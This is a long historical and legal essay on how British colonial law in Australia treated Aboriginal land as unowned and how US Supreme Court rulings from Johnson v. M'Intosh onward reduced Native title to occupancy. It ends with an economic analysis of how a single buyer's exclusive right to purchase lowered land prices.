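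He did not apply the duty to cultivate evenly. In his view, a European nation still owned the territory it left uncultivated and did not have to explain itself. He also protected Arab herders, unless another nation was in absolute want of land, because they used their country "after their manner". He did not give North American hunters the same protection, although they also used their land after their manner.

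### Replies at the time

Roger Williams, a minister whom Massachusetts banished in 1635, answered Winthrop's argument more than half a century before Locke published his own. Williams said that the Indians hunted over their whole country and burned the undergrowth once or twice a year to keep it open. He compared their land to the great deer parks of English noblemen, where nobody thought a stranger could settle. John Cotton, a fellow minister, replied that noblemen also did other useful things with their estates, and that burning millions of acres for pastime gave no just title to a continent.

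William Blackstone accepted that Europeans could colonize uninhabited countries. But he wrote, with some sarcasm, that those who had won lasting fame by "civilizing mankind" should have considered whether reason or Christianity allowed them to drive out or massacre harmless natives.

Immanuel Kant gave the fullest answer in 1797, nine years after Britain colonized New South Wales. He argued that settlers could go where they encroached on nobody's use of the land. Where hunters or herders depended on large open regions, settlers needed a contract that did not exploit the inhabitants' ignorance of what ceding land meant. He dismissed as specious the argument that colonies benefit the world and civilize "crude peoples". *Nomads, Territory and the Kantian State* reports a general consensus that Kant was far more critical of colonialism than many of his predecessors and contemporaries, though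 his opposition may have been more limited than it first appears.

### Why Britain did not buy Australia

In North America, British colonists and governments usually bought land from Indians, though often by fraud or under pressure, and in 1763 George III allowed only the Crown to make such purchases. In *Why Terra Nullius?* (2005), Stuart Banner asks why the same government took Australia only twenty-five years later without buying any of it.

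James Cook's orders make the treatment of Australia as unowned land harder to explain. The British Admiralty's *Secret Instructions to Captain Cook, 30 June 1768*, which the Lords signed on 30 July despite the date in the title, directed him to look for a southern continent. If he found people there, he was to befriend them and take possession of "Convenient Situations" with their consent. If he found nobody, he was to put up marks and inscriptions as first discoverer. The Earl of Morton, president of the Royal Society, separately advised him that native peoples were the legal possessors of their countries and that no European nation could settle among them without their agreement.

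Cook claimed land he knew was inhabited, without the inhabitants' consent. At Botany Bay in April 1770, two men with spears opposed his landing, and he had his party fire on them. He later wrote that all the local people seemed to want was for the visitors to leave. On 22 August, on an island off Cape York, he hoisted the flag, claimed the whole eastern coast for George III and had his men fire three volleys. As he returned to the ship, he noted fires on the land and islands all around, "a certain sign they are Inhabited", according to the Museum of Australian Democracy's commentary *Secret Instructions to Lieutenant Cook 30 July 1768 (GB)*.

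Banner's explanation is based on what Cook and the naturalist Joseph Banks reported when they got home. They had seen few people. Banks guessed that the interior was empty, since nobody there farmed and people so far inland could not live on fish. He told a parliamentary committee in 1779 that there were probably no more than fifty people around Botany Bay. Cook had seen no cultivated ground. The people also seemed too weak to resist. Banks told another committee in 1785 that they would soon abandon the country to newcomers. When the committee asked about buying land, he said that the inhabitants would accept nothing except food, which the British needed for themselves.

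These reports left officials with neither a moral nor a practical reason to buy the land. Officials who had learned that property in land begins with farming saw no owners to pay, and because the inhabitants posed little military threat, there was no need to pay them to avoid a war. Arthur Phillip, the first governor of New South Wales, sailed in 1787 with instructions to win the inhabitants' goodwill and authority to grant land, but no instructions to buy it from them.

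The British soon learned that much of this was wrong. Phillip wrote in May 1788 that the natives were far more numerous than anyone had supposed, with at least 1,500 around Botany Bay and the harbours just to the north. (Modern estimates for the whole continent mostly run from about 300,000 to a million.) Bennelong, a Wangal man who lived for a time among the British, told David Collins, the colony's judge-advocate, that an island in Sydney Harbour had been his father's, was now his, and that he meant to give it to a friend. But by the time Collins published this in 1798, smallpox had killed perhaps half the people around Sydney, and colonists held farms under grants from the Crown.

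### War and removal in Tasmania

Britain settled Tasmania, then called Van Diemen's Land, in 1803. Most estimates put its Aboriginal population then between 3,000 and 10,000. The number of colonists rose from about 2,000 in 1817 to 12,600 in 1824, and the government granted them the open grassland where Aboriginal bands hunted kangaroo.

War spread through the farming districts in the mid-1820s. In April 1828 Lieutenant-Governor George Arthur ordered Aboriginal people out of these districts. Bands that crossed them on seasonal journeys to the coast would need a passport signed by him. He declared martial law in November. In 1830 he offered £5 for each captured adult and £2 for each child. That October he sent some 2,200 soldiers, convicts and settlers across the island in a line to drive the remaining bands onto a peninsula. They captured two people and killed two. During the war colonists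 killed perhaps 600 to 900 Aboriginal people, and Aboriginal people killed more than 200 colonists. Disease and the abduction of women by seal hunters reduced the Aboriginal population further.

George Augustus Robinson, a builder and lay preacher, persuaded most of the survivors to give themselves up between 1830 and 1835. He travelled with Aboriginal guides, including a young woman named Truganini. The government sent about 200 people to Flinders Island in Bass Strait, where most of them died. In 1846 eight of the exiles wrote in a petition to Queen Victoria that they had never been prisoners, and that they had given up their country under an agreement with Arthur, which they had kept. The next year the government moved the remaining 47 to Oyster Cove, near Hobart.

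Historians disagree about this record, partly because it bears on whether the Tasmanians owned land. Keith Windschuttle argued in 2002 that the documents support only about 120 killings of Aboriginal people, that the original population was below 2,000, and that the Tasmanians had no concept of landownership and attacked farms for plunder. His critics answered that men who killed in the bush seldom wrote it down, and that Robinson's journals describe bands with their own territories. The petition of 1846 also counts against Windschuttle's view, because its signatories thought the country had been theirs to give up.

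Aboriginal Tasmanians lived on after Truganini died in 1876, although schoolbooks called her the last Tasmanian for a century afterwards. Fanny Cochrane Smith, born on Flinders Island, had eleven children, recorded Aboriginal songs on wax cylinders and lived until 1905. Other Aboriginal women had families with sealers on the Bass Strait islands, and their descendants kept up a distinct community there. In the 2021 census about 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander.

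Arthur came to believe that the British had made a fatal error by not making a treaty when they first settled the island. He advised the British government to negotiate with the inhabitants before colonizing other parts of Australia.

### Batman's agreement and Bourke's proclamation

John Batman, a Tasmanian grazier, had led armed parties in the war and in 1829 shot two wounded prisoners because they could not keep up. In May 1835 he crossed Bass Strait for a syndicate of investors, the Port Phillip Association, and in June he tried to buy the land around what is now Melbourne.

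Batman returned with deeds to two tracts totalling 600,000 acres. In return he had promised a yearly tribute and handed over goods that Victorian Collections lists as blankets, knives, tomahawks, scissors, looking-glasses, flour, handkerchiefs and shirts. The deeds are doubtful evidence of a sale. Deadly Story's *Batman treaty* points out that the same eight men are named as sellers on both, although the second tract, near Geelong, was the country of a different people, the Wathaurong. Some historians think the men believed they were holding a *tanderrum*, a ceremony that gave strangers temporary permission to use their country.

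The colonial government voided the deal without investigating whether the sellers had understood it. Governor Sir Richard Bourke's *Proclamation*, signed in Sydney on 26 August 1835, declared every such "treaty, bargain, and contract with the Aboriginal Natives" void against the rights of the Crown. Anyone who held land under one without a government licence was a trespasser on "the vacant Lands of the Crown". The proclamation applied from Cape York to Wilson's Promontory and inland to the 129th meridian. This area was more than half the continent, and no European had yet seen most of it.

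Officials could reach this result by claiming that only the Crova could buy the land or by treating it as unowned, and the difference mattered to the Aboriginal holders. According to eMelbourne's *Batman's Treaties*, the imperial and colonial governments relied on the Crown's exclusive right of pre-emption, which let them avoid deciding whether Aboriginal people could sell land or whether Batman had treated them fairly. They were also worried about the cost of settlements beyond their control. But an exclusive right to buy land implies that someone else has an interest in it to sell, and in North America the Crown had used this right to buy land. Bourke's word "vacant" implies that there was no seller, and the Crown acted on that view. It opened the district to settlers in 1836 and auctioned town lots in Melbourne in 1837. It allowed the Association £7,000 off the price of Crown land for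 its expenses, but it never bought the land from the Kulin, the group of peoples to whom it belonged.

### Why humanitarian pressure did not change the rule

Bourke issued his proclamation while reformers had unusual influence in London. Parliament had voted in 1833 to abolish slavery in most of the empire, and some of the campaigners against slavery then took up the treatment of the empire's indigenous subjects. In 1837 a House of Commons committee reported that native inhabitants had an "incontrovertible right to their own soil". MoAD notes that many people at the time agreed that Aboriginal Australians had rights in land. Around 1840 James Stephen, the senior official at the Colonial Office, recorded the unexpected news that Australian tribes had held well-defined tracts as their property before the British came.

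Lord Glenelg, the colonial secretary and a prominent humanitarian, had already explained why he would not act on such a right in New South Wales. In 1836 he approved Bourke's refusal to recognize Batman's purchase of land from Aboriginal people, because recognizing it would undermine the foundation of all property rights in the colony. Every farm in New South Wales depended on a Crown grant. If the Crown had never owned the land, its grants were worthless, and so were the mortgages and sales that followed them. Banner concludes that the rule that Aboriginal people did not own land outlived the beliefs behind it because so many people now had an interest in keeping it.

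Even in a new colony, with no old grants to protect, the reformers failed. The royal letters patent that set up South Australia in 1836 protected the right of Aboriginal people to occupy and enjoy land they actually occupied. The colony's commissioners promised to respect this right, then surveyed and sold the land as if Aboriginal people did not occupy it.

Reformers increasingly asked for measures that left settlers' titles alone, such as reserves, rations and officials to protect Aboriginal people. Robinson became chief protector at Port Phillip. In 1848 Earl Grey, then colonial secretary, insisted that leases of Crown land to sheep farmers should not stop Aboriginal people from hunting there. This concession gave them, at least on paper, access to land that the Crown still treated as its own.

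### Two court cases

Settlers sometimes challenged the Crown's title. In 1847 a coal miner named Brown argued in the Supreme Court of New South Wales that the Crown could not reserve the coal under land it had granted, because it had never possessed that land. The court ruled that the Crown had owned all the colony's waste land since 1788.

Forty years later another dispute among colonists produced the most influential statement of the rule. In 1823 the governor had granted 1,400 acres near Sydney and reserved a right to take back up to ten acres for public purposes. The government used this right in 1882 to make a park. William Cooper, who now held the land, argued that English law forbade a reservation that could take effect so far in the future. In *Cooper v Stuart* (1889), Lord Watson of the Privy Council therefore had to decide how much English law had reached the colony by 1823. Using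 Blackstone's distinction between conquered and uninhabited countries, he classed New South Wales as uninhabited because, he said, it had been "practically unoccupied, without settled inhabitants or settled law" when Britain peacefully annexed it. He held that English law had arrived with the colonists as far as it suited their circumstances, and that the rule Cooper relied on did not suit a new colony.

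Cooper lost his ten acres. No Aboriginal person took part in the case, and neither side had reason to produce evidence about who lived around Sydney in 1788. Yet Australian courts treated Watson's description as settling the colony's legal character.

The Yolngu, Aboriginal clans living on the Gove Peninsula in the far north, tested the doctrine in *Milirrpum v Nabalco* (1971), after the Commonwealth government leased part of the peninsula to a bauxite mining company. Justice Richard Blackburn of the Supreme Court of the Northern Territory heard them explain how their law allotted land, ritual duties and sacred sites among the clans. He wrote that if any system could be called "a government of laws, and not of men", it was theirs. On the facts, he rejected Watson's picture of a people without settled law.

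The Yolngu still lost. Blackburn held that the classification of New South Wales as a settled colony was a question of law, which new evidence about Aboriginal society could not reopen, and that Australian common law had never recognized communal native title. He was also not satisfied that the plaintiffs' clans had held the same areas in 1788. Even if they had, he found it easier on the evidence to say that the clan belonged to the land than the reverse. He did not think this relationship amounted to property, because a clan could not sell its land and did not clearly exclude others from it.

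For centuries, many English landowners would have failed this last test because they held family estates under settlements that prevented them from selling. Nobody doubted that they had property. Blackburn's other ground, that Australian law had no doctrine of native title, lasted until the High Court of Australia rejected it in 1992.

### The dispute over the phrase

Cook, Phillip and Bourke did not use the term "terra nullius". It became familiar in Australia only after the International Court of Justice discussed it in its 1975 opinion on Western Sahara and the historian Henry Reynolds made it central to *The Law of the Land* (1987). Reynolds distinguished land without a sovereign from land without an owner. He argued that even if Britain could claim sovereignty, it had no good legal ground for ignoring Aboriginal property.

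Michael Connor attacked this account in *The Invention of Terra Nullius* (2005). He did not find the phrase in the records of Australia's founding, and he accused historians of inventing a doctrine, blurring its two meanings, and then blaming the British for applying it. Fitzmaurice agrees that the phrase came later. International lawyers adopted it around the beginning of the twentieth century, partly to discuss the polar regions. But he treats it as a name for a much older line of natural-law argument, based on the first-taker rule, that both colonizers and their critics had used.

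Connor is right that nobody announced a doctrine of terra nullius in 1788, and historians will not find officials who adopted it. But his evidence does not change what the land policy was. Bourke called more than half the continent "vacant" in a proclamation about contracts with the people who lived there.

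## How the Marshall Court reduced Native American title to occupancy

American courts accepted that Native nations had rights in their land, and never adopted the rule that Bourke proclaimed in Australia. The United States signed treaties to buy Native land. In an 1823 Supreme Court decision, though, Chief Justice John Marshall held that European discovery had left Native nations a right to occupy the land, while the government held the title.

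### The purchases behind Johnson v. M'Intosh

In July 1773, at the British post of Kaskaskia, chiefs of the Illinois sold two tracts of land to a merchant named William Murray and his partners. In October 1775, chiefs of the Piankeshaw sold two more, along the Wabash River, to a group that included the governor of Virginia and Thomas Johnson of Maryland. According to the agreed facts in the later lawsuit, reprinted in Justia's *Johnson & Graham's Lessee v. McIntosh*, the buyers paid $24,000 for the Illinois land and $31,000 for the Piankeshaw land. Each negotiation lasted a month and was held in public with interpreters. Both sides in the lawsuit accepted that the sellers had understood the deeds, which nobody could claim about Batman's purchase at Port Phillip.

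The buyers knew that George III had forbidden private purchases west of the Appalachians in 1763, so their deeds conveyed the land either to them or to the king for their benefit, whichever was lawful. The Revolution kept them from taking possession, and from 1781 to 1816 they petitioned Congress unsuccessfully to confirm their title. Meanwhile, the nations that had sold them the land ceded the region to the United States by treaty. In 1818 the government sold 11,560 acres of it to William M'Intosh.

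Johnson's son and grandson inherited his share and sued M'Intosh for those acres. No Illinois or Piankeshaw people took part in the case. The agreed facts placed M'Intosh's land inside the 1775 purchase, but according to Justia, the two properties were apparently separate. If so, the parties wanted a ruling on whether such purchases were valid at all, rather than a settlement of a dispute over particular land.

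### Marshall's argument

Marshall asked whether United States courts could recognize a title that came from Native sellers. He accepted that the chiefs had their people's authority to sell and that their nations had rightfully possessed the land. But he wrote that title to land depends entirely on the law of the nation where the land lies. He took that nation to be the United States, although the sale had been valid under Piankeshaw law when it was made in 1775.

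He then reasoned as follows:

1. European governments wanted to avoid fighting one another over America, so they agreed that discovery gave title against all other European governments. Marshall cited Henry VII's patent to Cabot as early evidence.
2. Since other Europeans had to keep out, only the discovering nation could acquire land from the inhabitants.
3. The inhabitants therefore lost the power to sell to whomever they pleased. They were still "the rightful occupants of the soil" and could use it as they chose.
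4. The Crown had granted land to colonists while Native nations still lived on it, and nobody had treated those grants as void. So the Crown must have held the underlying title, subject to the right of occupancy.
5. Britain's title passed to the American states at independence, and Virginia ceded its claim north-west of the Ohio to the United States in 1784.
6. Two parties cannot both hold absolute title to the same land. The United States held it, so Johnson could not have bought it from the Piankeshaw.

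The argument is weakest where it uses an agreement among Europeans to limit what the Piankeshaw could sell. France and England could agree to stay out of each other's territory, but the Piankeshaw were not party to that agreement.

Marshall could have ruled against Johnson's heirs and left Native ownership intact. He also reasoned that anyone who buys land inside a Native nation's territory holds it under that nation's laws, and that the nation can take it back. The Piankeshaw had later ceded the whole area to the United States without setting aside the buyers' land, so they had presumably cancelled the sale. The legal historian Lindsay Robertson argues that Marshall ruled more broadly to help Virginia's war veterans, whom the state had paid with grants of Chickasaw land.

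Marshall would not defend the principle he was applying. He declined to discuss whether farmers have a right "on abstract principles" to expel hunters, which was Locke's and Vattel's question. He conceded that converting "the discovery of an inhabited country into conquest" might look extravagant. But he wrote that if a country has been acquired and held under that principle, and most people's property originates in it, the principle "becomes the law of the land and cannot be questioned". Lord Glenelg gave much the same reason in 1836 for refusing to recognize Batman's purchase.

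In *Johnson*, Marshall also had to explain why the usual rule of conquest, under which the defeated keep their property, did not protect Native nations. He stated the rule, which he applied ten years later to Percheman's farm in Florida, but made an exception for "fierce savages whose occupation was war", who in his view could neither merge with the conquerors nor live under them as a separate people. The agreed facts of the case, however, described nations with known boundaries, chiefs who had authority to sell, and a customary way of sharing out the price.

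The right of occupancy that remained let a nation stay on its land indefinitely and keep settlers off it. Only the government could extinguish that right, "by purchase or by conquest". A nation that wanted to sell therefore had only one lawful buyer, which lowered the price.

### The Cherokee go to court

Georgia wanted Cherokee land without waiting for the Cherokee to sell. In 1802 Thomas Jefferson's administration had promised to extinguish Native title inside Georgia, as soon as it could do so peaceably and on reasonable terms, in exchange for the state's western lands. In 1792, in notes quoted in *The Doctrine of Discovery and the Elusive Definition of Indian Title* (Watson, 2012), Jefferson had described the federal right as the sole right to buy from Native nations "whenever they should be willing to sell". In 1803 he privately told William Henry Harrison, governor of the Indiana Territory,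 how to make them willing. Government trading posts would let their leading men run into debt, which they would then pay off by giving up land.

The Cherokee ceded land in a series of treaties and then refused to cede more. They had farms and a newspaper printed partly in their own script, and in 1827 they adopted a written constitution. Georgia responded by declaring Cherokee law void and extending its own law over Cherokee country from June 1830. The Cherokee asked the Supreme Court to stop the state. Their complaint also rejected the discoverer's exclusive right to buy Native land, arguing that Native owners had never agreed to it.

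The Constitution allows a foreign state to sue an American state in the Supreme Court. In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), Marshall agreed that the Cherokee were a state, able to manage their own affairs, but held that they were not a foreign one, so the Court could not hear their case. He called Native nations "domestic dependent nations" and wrote that their relation to the United States "resembles that of a ward to his guardian". A ward can normally get a court to intervene if his guardian lets someone else take his property, but Marshall's comparison helped to deny the Cherokee a hearing in the Supreme Court.

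Georgia soon gave the Court a case it could hear. The state required white people living in Cherokee country to get a licence and swear loyalty to Georgia. Samuel Worcester, a missionary from Vermont, refused, and a Georgia court sentenced him to four years' hard labour. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832) Marshall held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory and that the conviction was void.

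Marshall also revised his account of discovery, now describing it as an arrangement among Europeans that "could not affect the rights of those already in possession". It gave the discoverer the exclusive right to buy whatever land the inhabitants were willing to sell. In *Johnson* he had treated the colonial charters as real grants of the soil, but now he called them "blank paper" as far as Native rights were concerned. This repaired the weak step in his earlier argument. However, he did not overrule *Johnson*, so later judges could choose between the two opinions.

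### Occupants or owners

Watson calls the two resulting views of Indian title "limited possessor" and "limited owner". On the limited-possessor view, from *Johnson*, discovery transferred ownership to the European nation and left Native nations a right to live on the land. On the limited-owner view, from *Worcester*, Native nations still own the land and have lost only the freedom to choose their buyer.

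Suppose Georgia grants a settler a plot that a Cherokee family farms. If the Cherokee are limited possessors, the settler already owns the plot and can move in once the government extinguishes their right to occupy it. If they are limited owners, the settler has only a chance of getting the plot if the Cherokee someday sell. Either way, the settler has to wait. The difference matters most when the government takes the land, because an owner can normally demand compensation.

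The justices had already disagreed about Native title before *Johnson*, in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), a dispute over land that Georgia had sold while Native nations still held it. Marshall wrote in a single sentence that Native title did not prevent the state from holding title too. Justice William Johnson dissented. He thought Georgia could only buy the land "when the proprietors should be pleased to sell", and he asked how a right to buy ownership could itself be ownership. Robert Goodloe Harper, one of the lawyers defending Georgia's title, used Vattel's language to tell the Court that Native nations had no "true and legal possession". Thirteen years later, the buyers in *Johnson* hired Harper to argue that Native nations could sell their land to anyone.

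Some lawyers still defend the ownership view. The law professor Michael Blumm describes Indian title as full ownership subject to the government's right of pre-emption, and points out that the Supreme Court has several times called it as sacred as full ownership. Robert Coulter of the Indian Law Resource Center, which represents indigenous peoples, argues that discovery never gave the United States any ownership of Native land.

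Watson would prefer them to be right but concludes that the Court decided otherwise. After Marshall died in 1835, the justices returned to *Johnson*. In 1846 they wrote that Native nations had never been regarded as owners of their territories, and in 1873 that nobody had ever doubted *Johnson*. Watson found that the Court had never quoted Marshall's statement that the charters were blank paper. His reading of the cases is convincing, and the Court's later rulings on compensation are hard to reconcile with the other view.

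### Removal despite Worcester

Andrew Jackson, president since 1829, supported Georgia. At his urging, Congress had passed the Indian Removal Act in May 1830, by 102 votes to 97 in the House of Representatives. It authorized him to offer Native nations land west of the Mississippi in exchange for their land in the East, but not to expel anyone by force.

Jackson wrote that the *Worcester* decision had "fell still born". He probably never said the more famous line about letting Marshall enforce it. Georgia kept Worcester in prison until January 1833, when the governor released him after he stopped pressing his case. By then the state was giving Cherokee farms to its citizens by lottery.

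The federal government still wanted to buy the land. In December 1835 its agents signed the Treaty of New Echota with a small group of Cherokee who thought removal was inevitable and had no authority from the Cherokee government. The signers gave up all Cherokee land in the East for $5 million and land in what is now Oklahoma. After the Senate had ratified the treaty by a single vote, the principal chief, John Ross, sent Congress a protest with more than 15,000 names, out of a nation of perhaps 17,000.

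In 1838 soldiers forced most of the remaining Cherokee, about 16,000 people, into camps and then sent them west. Elizur Butler, a missionary and doctor who had gone to prison with Worcester, estimated that more than 4,000 died in the camps and on the journey. The exact number is uncertain. During the 1830s the United States removed some 80,000 Native people from the East, including Choctaw, Creek, Chickasaw and Seminole.

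*Worcester* protected the Cherokee against Georgia, but their treaty was with the United States, which had the exclusive right to buy their land under either view of Indian title and could choose whom to treat as the seller. When the Seneca of New York challenged a removal treaty, arguing that their chiefs had not properly agreed to it, the Supreme Court ruled in 1857 that judges could not question how a ratified treaty had been made.

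### From wardship to plenary power

Congress stopped making treaties with Native nations in 1871 and began to legislate for them. In 1885 it made serious crimes between Native people on their own land punishable in federal courts. Congress has only the powers the Constitution lists, and none of them plainly covered this law, but the Supreme Court upheld it in *United States v. Kagama* (1886). The Court called Native nations "wards of the nation" and reasoned that their weakness gave Congress a duty to protect them, and with that duty the power to govern them. Marshall had used wardship to explain why the Cherokee could not sue, but the Court now used it to justify plenary power, a nearly unlimited authority over Native nations.

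*Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) applied this power to land. Under the Treaty of Medicine Lodge (1867), the United States could take no more of the Kiowa and Comanche reservation unless three-quarters of the adult men signed. In 1892 federal commissioners collected signatures for an agreement to divide part of the reservation into individual plots and sell the rest to settlers. The Kiowa objected that the interpreters had misled them, and the Interior Department reported that there were too few signatures. After Congress enacted a revised version in 1900 without asking the residents to approve the changes, Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued.

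The justices ruled unanimously against him. Justice Edward White wrote that Congress could break a treaty with a Native nation, that courts had to presume Congress had acted in good faith, and that the sale was "a mere change in the form of investment" of tribal property. The government had opened more than two million acres of the reservation to settlers while the case was still in the courts.

### Tee-Hit-Ton and Sherrill

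In 1951 the US Forest Service sold timber from land in south-eastern Alaska that the Tee-Hit-Ton, a clan of the Tlingit people, had used for generations. The clan asked for compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. The government answered that the clan's title was only "a permissive right" that the government could end at any time.

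In *Tee-Hit-Ton Indians v. United States* (1955) the Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that Indian title was "not a property right" unless Congress had recognized it as ownership, for example in a treaty. The government could end unrecognized title without paying. Justice Stanley Reed, who wrote the opinion, relied on *Johnson* and said every American schoolboy knew that conquerors had taken the continent from its tribes by force. That history fit the case poorly, since the United States had bought Alaska from Russia and had never made a land treaty with the Tlingit. Reed also noted the government's warning that similar pending claims, with interest, came to $9 billion.

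The decision left Native nations with land rights they could enforce against everyone except the federal government. A nation with unrecognized title can still evict a trespasser. The standard handbook on federal Indian law, which Watson cites, says the rule has little relevance today, and a treaty or statute protects most of the land that Native nations still hold. Nations that lost land held under unrecognized title had to ask Congress for compensation. Alaska Natives got it in 1971, when Congress extinguished their remaining claims in exchange for about 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion.

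In a 1794 treaty, the United States acknowledged the Oneida's reservation of about 300,000 acres in New York, but the state bought nearly all of it, mostly without the federal approval that the law required. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that the Oneida could still sue over one of these purchases, made in 1795. In 1997 and 1998 the Oneida bought some of the old reservation on the open market, in the city of Sherrill. They argued that they now held ownership of these plots and their ancient sovereignty over them, and so did not owe the city property tax.

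The Oneida lost *City of Sherrill v. Oneida Indian Nation* (2005) by eight votes to one. In her first footnote, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg cited the doctrine of discovery as the source of the government's title to land that Native nations occupied. Her main reason for ruling against the Oneida was delay. They had waited about two centuries and others had built towns there, so she held that the Oneida could not now revive "embers of sovereignty that long ago grew cold". Like Marshall in 1823, Ginsburg was protecting the expectations of people who had relied on the old transactions. But much of the delay was not the Oneida's fault, because federal courts had generally refused to hear such claims until 1974. Three months after *Sherrill*, an appeals court relied on it to cancel an award of about $248 million to the Cayuga, another New York nation.

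### The doctrine in 2025 and 2026

The Supreme Court has not overruled *Johnson*, *Lone Wolf*, *Tee-Hit-Ton* or *Sherrill*. It decided no Indian law case on the merits in either of its last two terms, the first such gap since before 1970, according to the Tribal Supreme Court Project's *Memorandum Update of Selected Cases During the October Term 2025* (2026). The gap may not be bad for Native nations, which lost 82 percent of their cases there in the ten terms before the Project began in 2001, though they won 70 percent between the 2015 and 2024 terms, according to Turtle Talk's *Fletcher in SCOTUSBlog*.

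Two justices want to revisit plenary power. In November 2025 the Court declined to hear *Quentin Veneno, Jr. v. United States*, in which a criminal defendant asked it to reconsider *Kagama*. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, dissented, calling plenary power "a theory that should make this Court blush", and went through the grounds on which *Kagama* rested. He wrote that the Court had itself rejected the government's argument from the power to regulate commerce with Native nations, and that the clause on federal territories did not cover tribal land inside a state. Discovery, as Marshall explained it in *Worcester*, had kept out rival Europeans and left Native self-government alone. Gorsuch also quoted a question from 1776: if sailing along a coast gives a right to a country, could the Japanese become the owners of Britain? He traced the remaining ground, wardship, to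 colonial prejudice.

The majority has moved a little in this direction. In *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023), which upheld a federal law on the adoption of Native children, it wrote that Congress's authority over Native nations must come from "the Constitution, not the atmosphere". Gorsuch concurred and praised the decision for going a long way toward restoring the original balance between federal, state and tribal powers.

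Even if Gorsuch prevailed, Native nations would not necessarily get stronger title to land. His dissent is about who may govern them, and he conceded that discovery may have barred private purchases without government approval, which is what *Johnson* decided. Thomas also seems to want a different outcome from Gorsuch. Turtle Talk's *Veneno v. United States* describes him as attacking both congressional power and tribal sovereignty. He has argued that Congress may lack the power to take land into trust for Native nations, an arrangement in which the government holds title for their benefit and the land is generally exempt from state and local tax. He made the argument in a case about some 13,000 acres that the government had taken into trust for the Oneida after they lost in *Sherrill*. A commentary published by Stanford Law School rejects his reading of the Constitution.

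Gorsuch himself cited *Lone Wolf* in *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020) as authority for Congress's power to break its promises. Writing for five justices, he held that the Muscogee (Creek) reservation still existed because Congress had never clearly ended it. A reservation's boundaries affect who may govern, prosecute and tax there, but not who owns each plot. In November 2026 a federal appeals court was due to hear a case that could settle whether the Osage reservation in Oklahoma still exists (Pablo, 2026, *U.S. appeals court to hear two major Oklahoma tribal sovereignty cases*).

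The United States' duties as guardian are harder to enforce than its powers. The Winnemucca Indian Colony in Nevada sued the United States for failing to protect water on land that the government holds in trust for the colony. The US Court of Federal Claims dismissed the case, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal because the colony could not point to a treaty, statute or regulation that required the government to pay for such a failure. In April 2026, the colony asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and its petition was still pending when the Tribal Supreme Court Project reported on 1 August.

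## The exclusive right to buy and its effect on land prices

Under Marshall's rulings, a Native nation could keep its land or sell it, but only the government could buy it. This exclusive right, called pre-emption, lowers the price even if the buyer is honest. A farmer who can sell to only one neighbour will usually get less than one who can take offers from the whole county.

### From colonial bans to New Zealand

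According to Kades's *The Dark Side of Efficiency* (2000), Massachusetts banned private purchases from Indians in 1634, and almost every British colony passed a similar law once its colonists were buying a lot of Indian land. French officials in Illinois seem to have let colonists buy directly. The ban was therefore each government's choice, not an automatic result of the doctrine of discovery.

The Royal Proclamation of October 1763 applied the ban to the whole western frontier. France had just given up its claims east of the Mississippi, and George III closed the country beyond the Appalachians to white settlement. Indians there could sell land only to the Crown, and only at a public meeting of the people concerned. The stated reason was that private buyers had committed "great frauds and abuses" that harmed the Crown's interests and angered the Indians. *Jefferson, the Norman Yoke, and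 American Indian Lands* (Williams, 1987) describes Indian land rights as one of the most contested issues in American public life for the next sixty years, until *Johnson v. M'Intosh*.

The United States kept the rule after independence. Under a 1790 statute, a purchase of Indian land was valid only if made by public treaty under federal authority, and later versions made it a crime for private citizens even to negotiate one. In August 1793 a confederacy of nations north of the Ohio told American commissioners that they had never agreed to the rule. If the king had promised the United States the sole right to buy their land, they said, that was a matter between the king and the Americans, "and not us". They considered themselves free to sell to anyone, but this did not help them find another buyer while Britain stayed out and American courts refused to recognize private deeds.

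In New Zealand, speculators rushed to buy land in 1839 because they expected Britain to annex the country. The New Zealand Company, a private colonizing firm, claimed about 20 million acres in return for goods worth £45,000. It had paid roughly a halfpenny an acre and was selling to settlers at £1 an acre. The English text of the Treaty of Waitangi (1840) gave the Crown pre-emption, the exclusive right to buy Māori land, and an ordinance of 1841 voided all other purchases. In all but one year from 1840 to 1865, the colonial government was the only lawful buyer of Māori land (Banner 2000, *Conquest by Contract*).

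### What a single buyer pays

Suppose a people holds 90 units of land. They would sell their least useful unit first, and they want more for each further unit because they have less land left to live on. They want at least 1 + *q*/10 dollars for the *q*-th unit, which is $1.10 for the first, $2 for the tenth and $10 for the ninetieth. Every unit is worth $10 to settlers.

If many settlers can buy, they will outbid each other until the price reaches $10 a unit. The people sell all 90 units for $900. The lowest prices they would have accepted for the individual units add up to $495 (treating land as finely divisible), so they gain $405.

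Now suppose there is only one buyer, who has to pay the same price for every unit. To get *q* units, the buyer must pay 1 + *q*/10 for each, for a profit of *q* × (9 − *q*/10). Profit is highest at 45 units, which cost $5.50 each. Buying more would raise the price of the first 45 units, so the buyer doesn't buy the other half of the land, even though settlers would value it more than its holders do.

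A single buyer who can bargain over each parcel separately does even better, paying only the lowest price each seller will accept. The buyer gets all 90 units for $495 and keeps the $405 that the sellers would have gained under competition.

| | Units sold | Paid to sellers | Sellers' gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing buyers | 90 | $900 | $405 | $0 |
| Single buyer, one price | 45 | $247.50 | $101.25 | $202.50 |
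| Single buyer, parcel by parcel | 90 | $495 | $0 | $405 |

Colonial governments negotiated one cession at a time, so they were closer to the parcel-by-parcel case. But the result for that case assumes that sellers cannot hold out for more. Kades points out that when only one nation held a piece of land, there was a single seller as well as a single buyer, and the price could fall anywhere between the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum. The United States therefore had to bargain well. It exploited divisions between and within nations, and it bluffed. In 1786 it implied it would attack the Shawnee if they refused its terms, although the Secretary of War later admitted that the country was "utterly unable" to fight an Indian war with any prospect of success.

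Settlers could not easily have kept prices down by private agreement. Kades imagines two buyers and two tracts, each of which will resell for $3. If both buyers bid low, they pay two cents a tract and make $2.98 each. A buyer who breaks the agreement and offers $1 a tract gets both and makes $4. Both therefore have a reason to break it, and if both do, they make $2 each and the sellers collect the difference. A ban on private purchases solves this problem and is easy to enforce, because courts only have to treat private buyers' deeds as worthless, including the one held by the heirs in *Johnson*. The Illinois and Piankeshaw benefited in that case because they had sold the same land twice, first to the companies and then to the United States.

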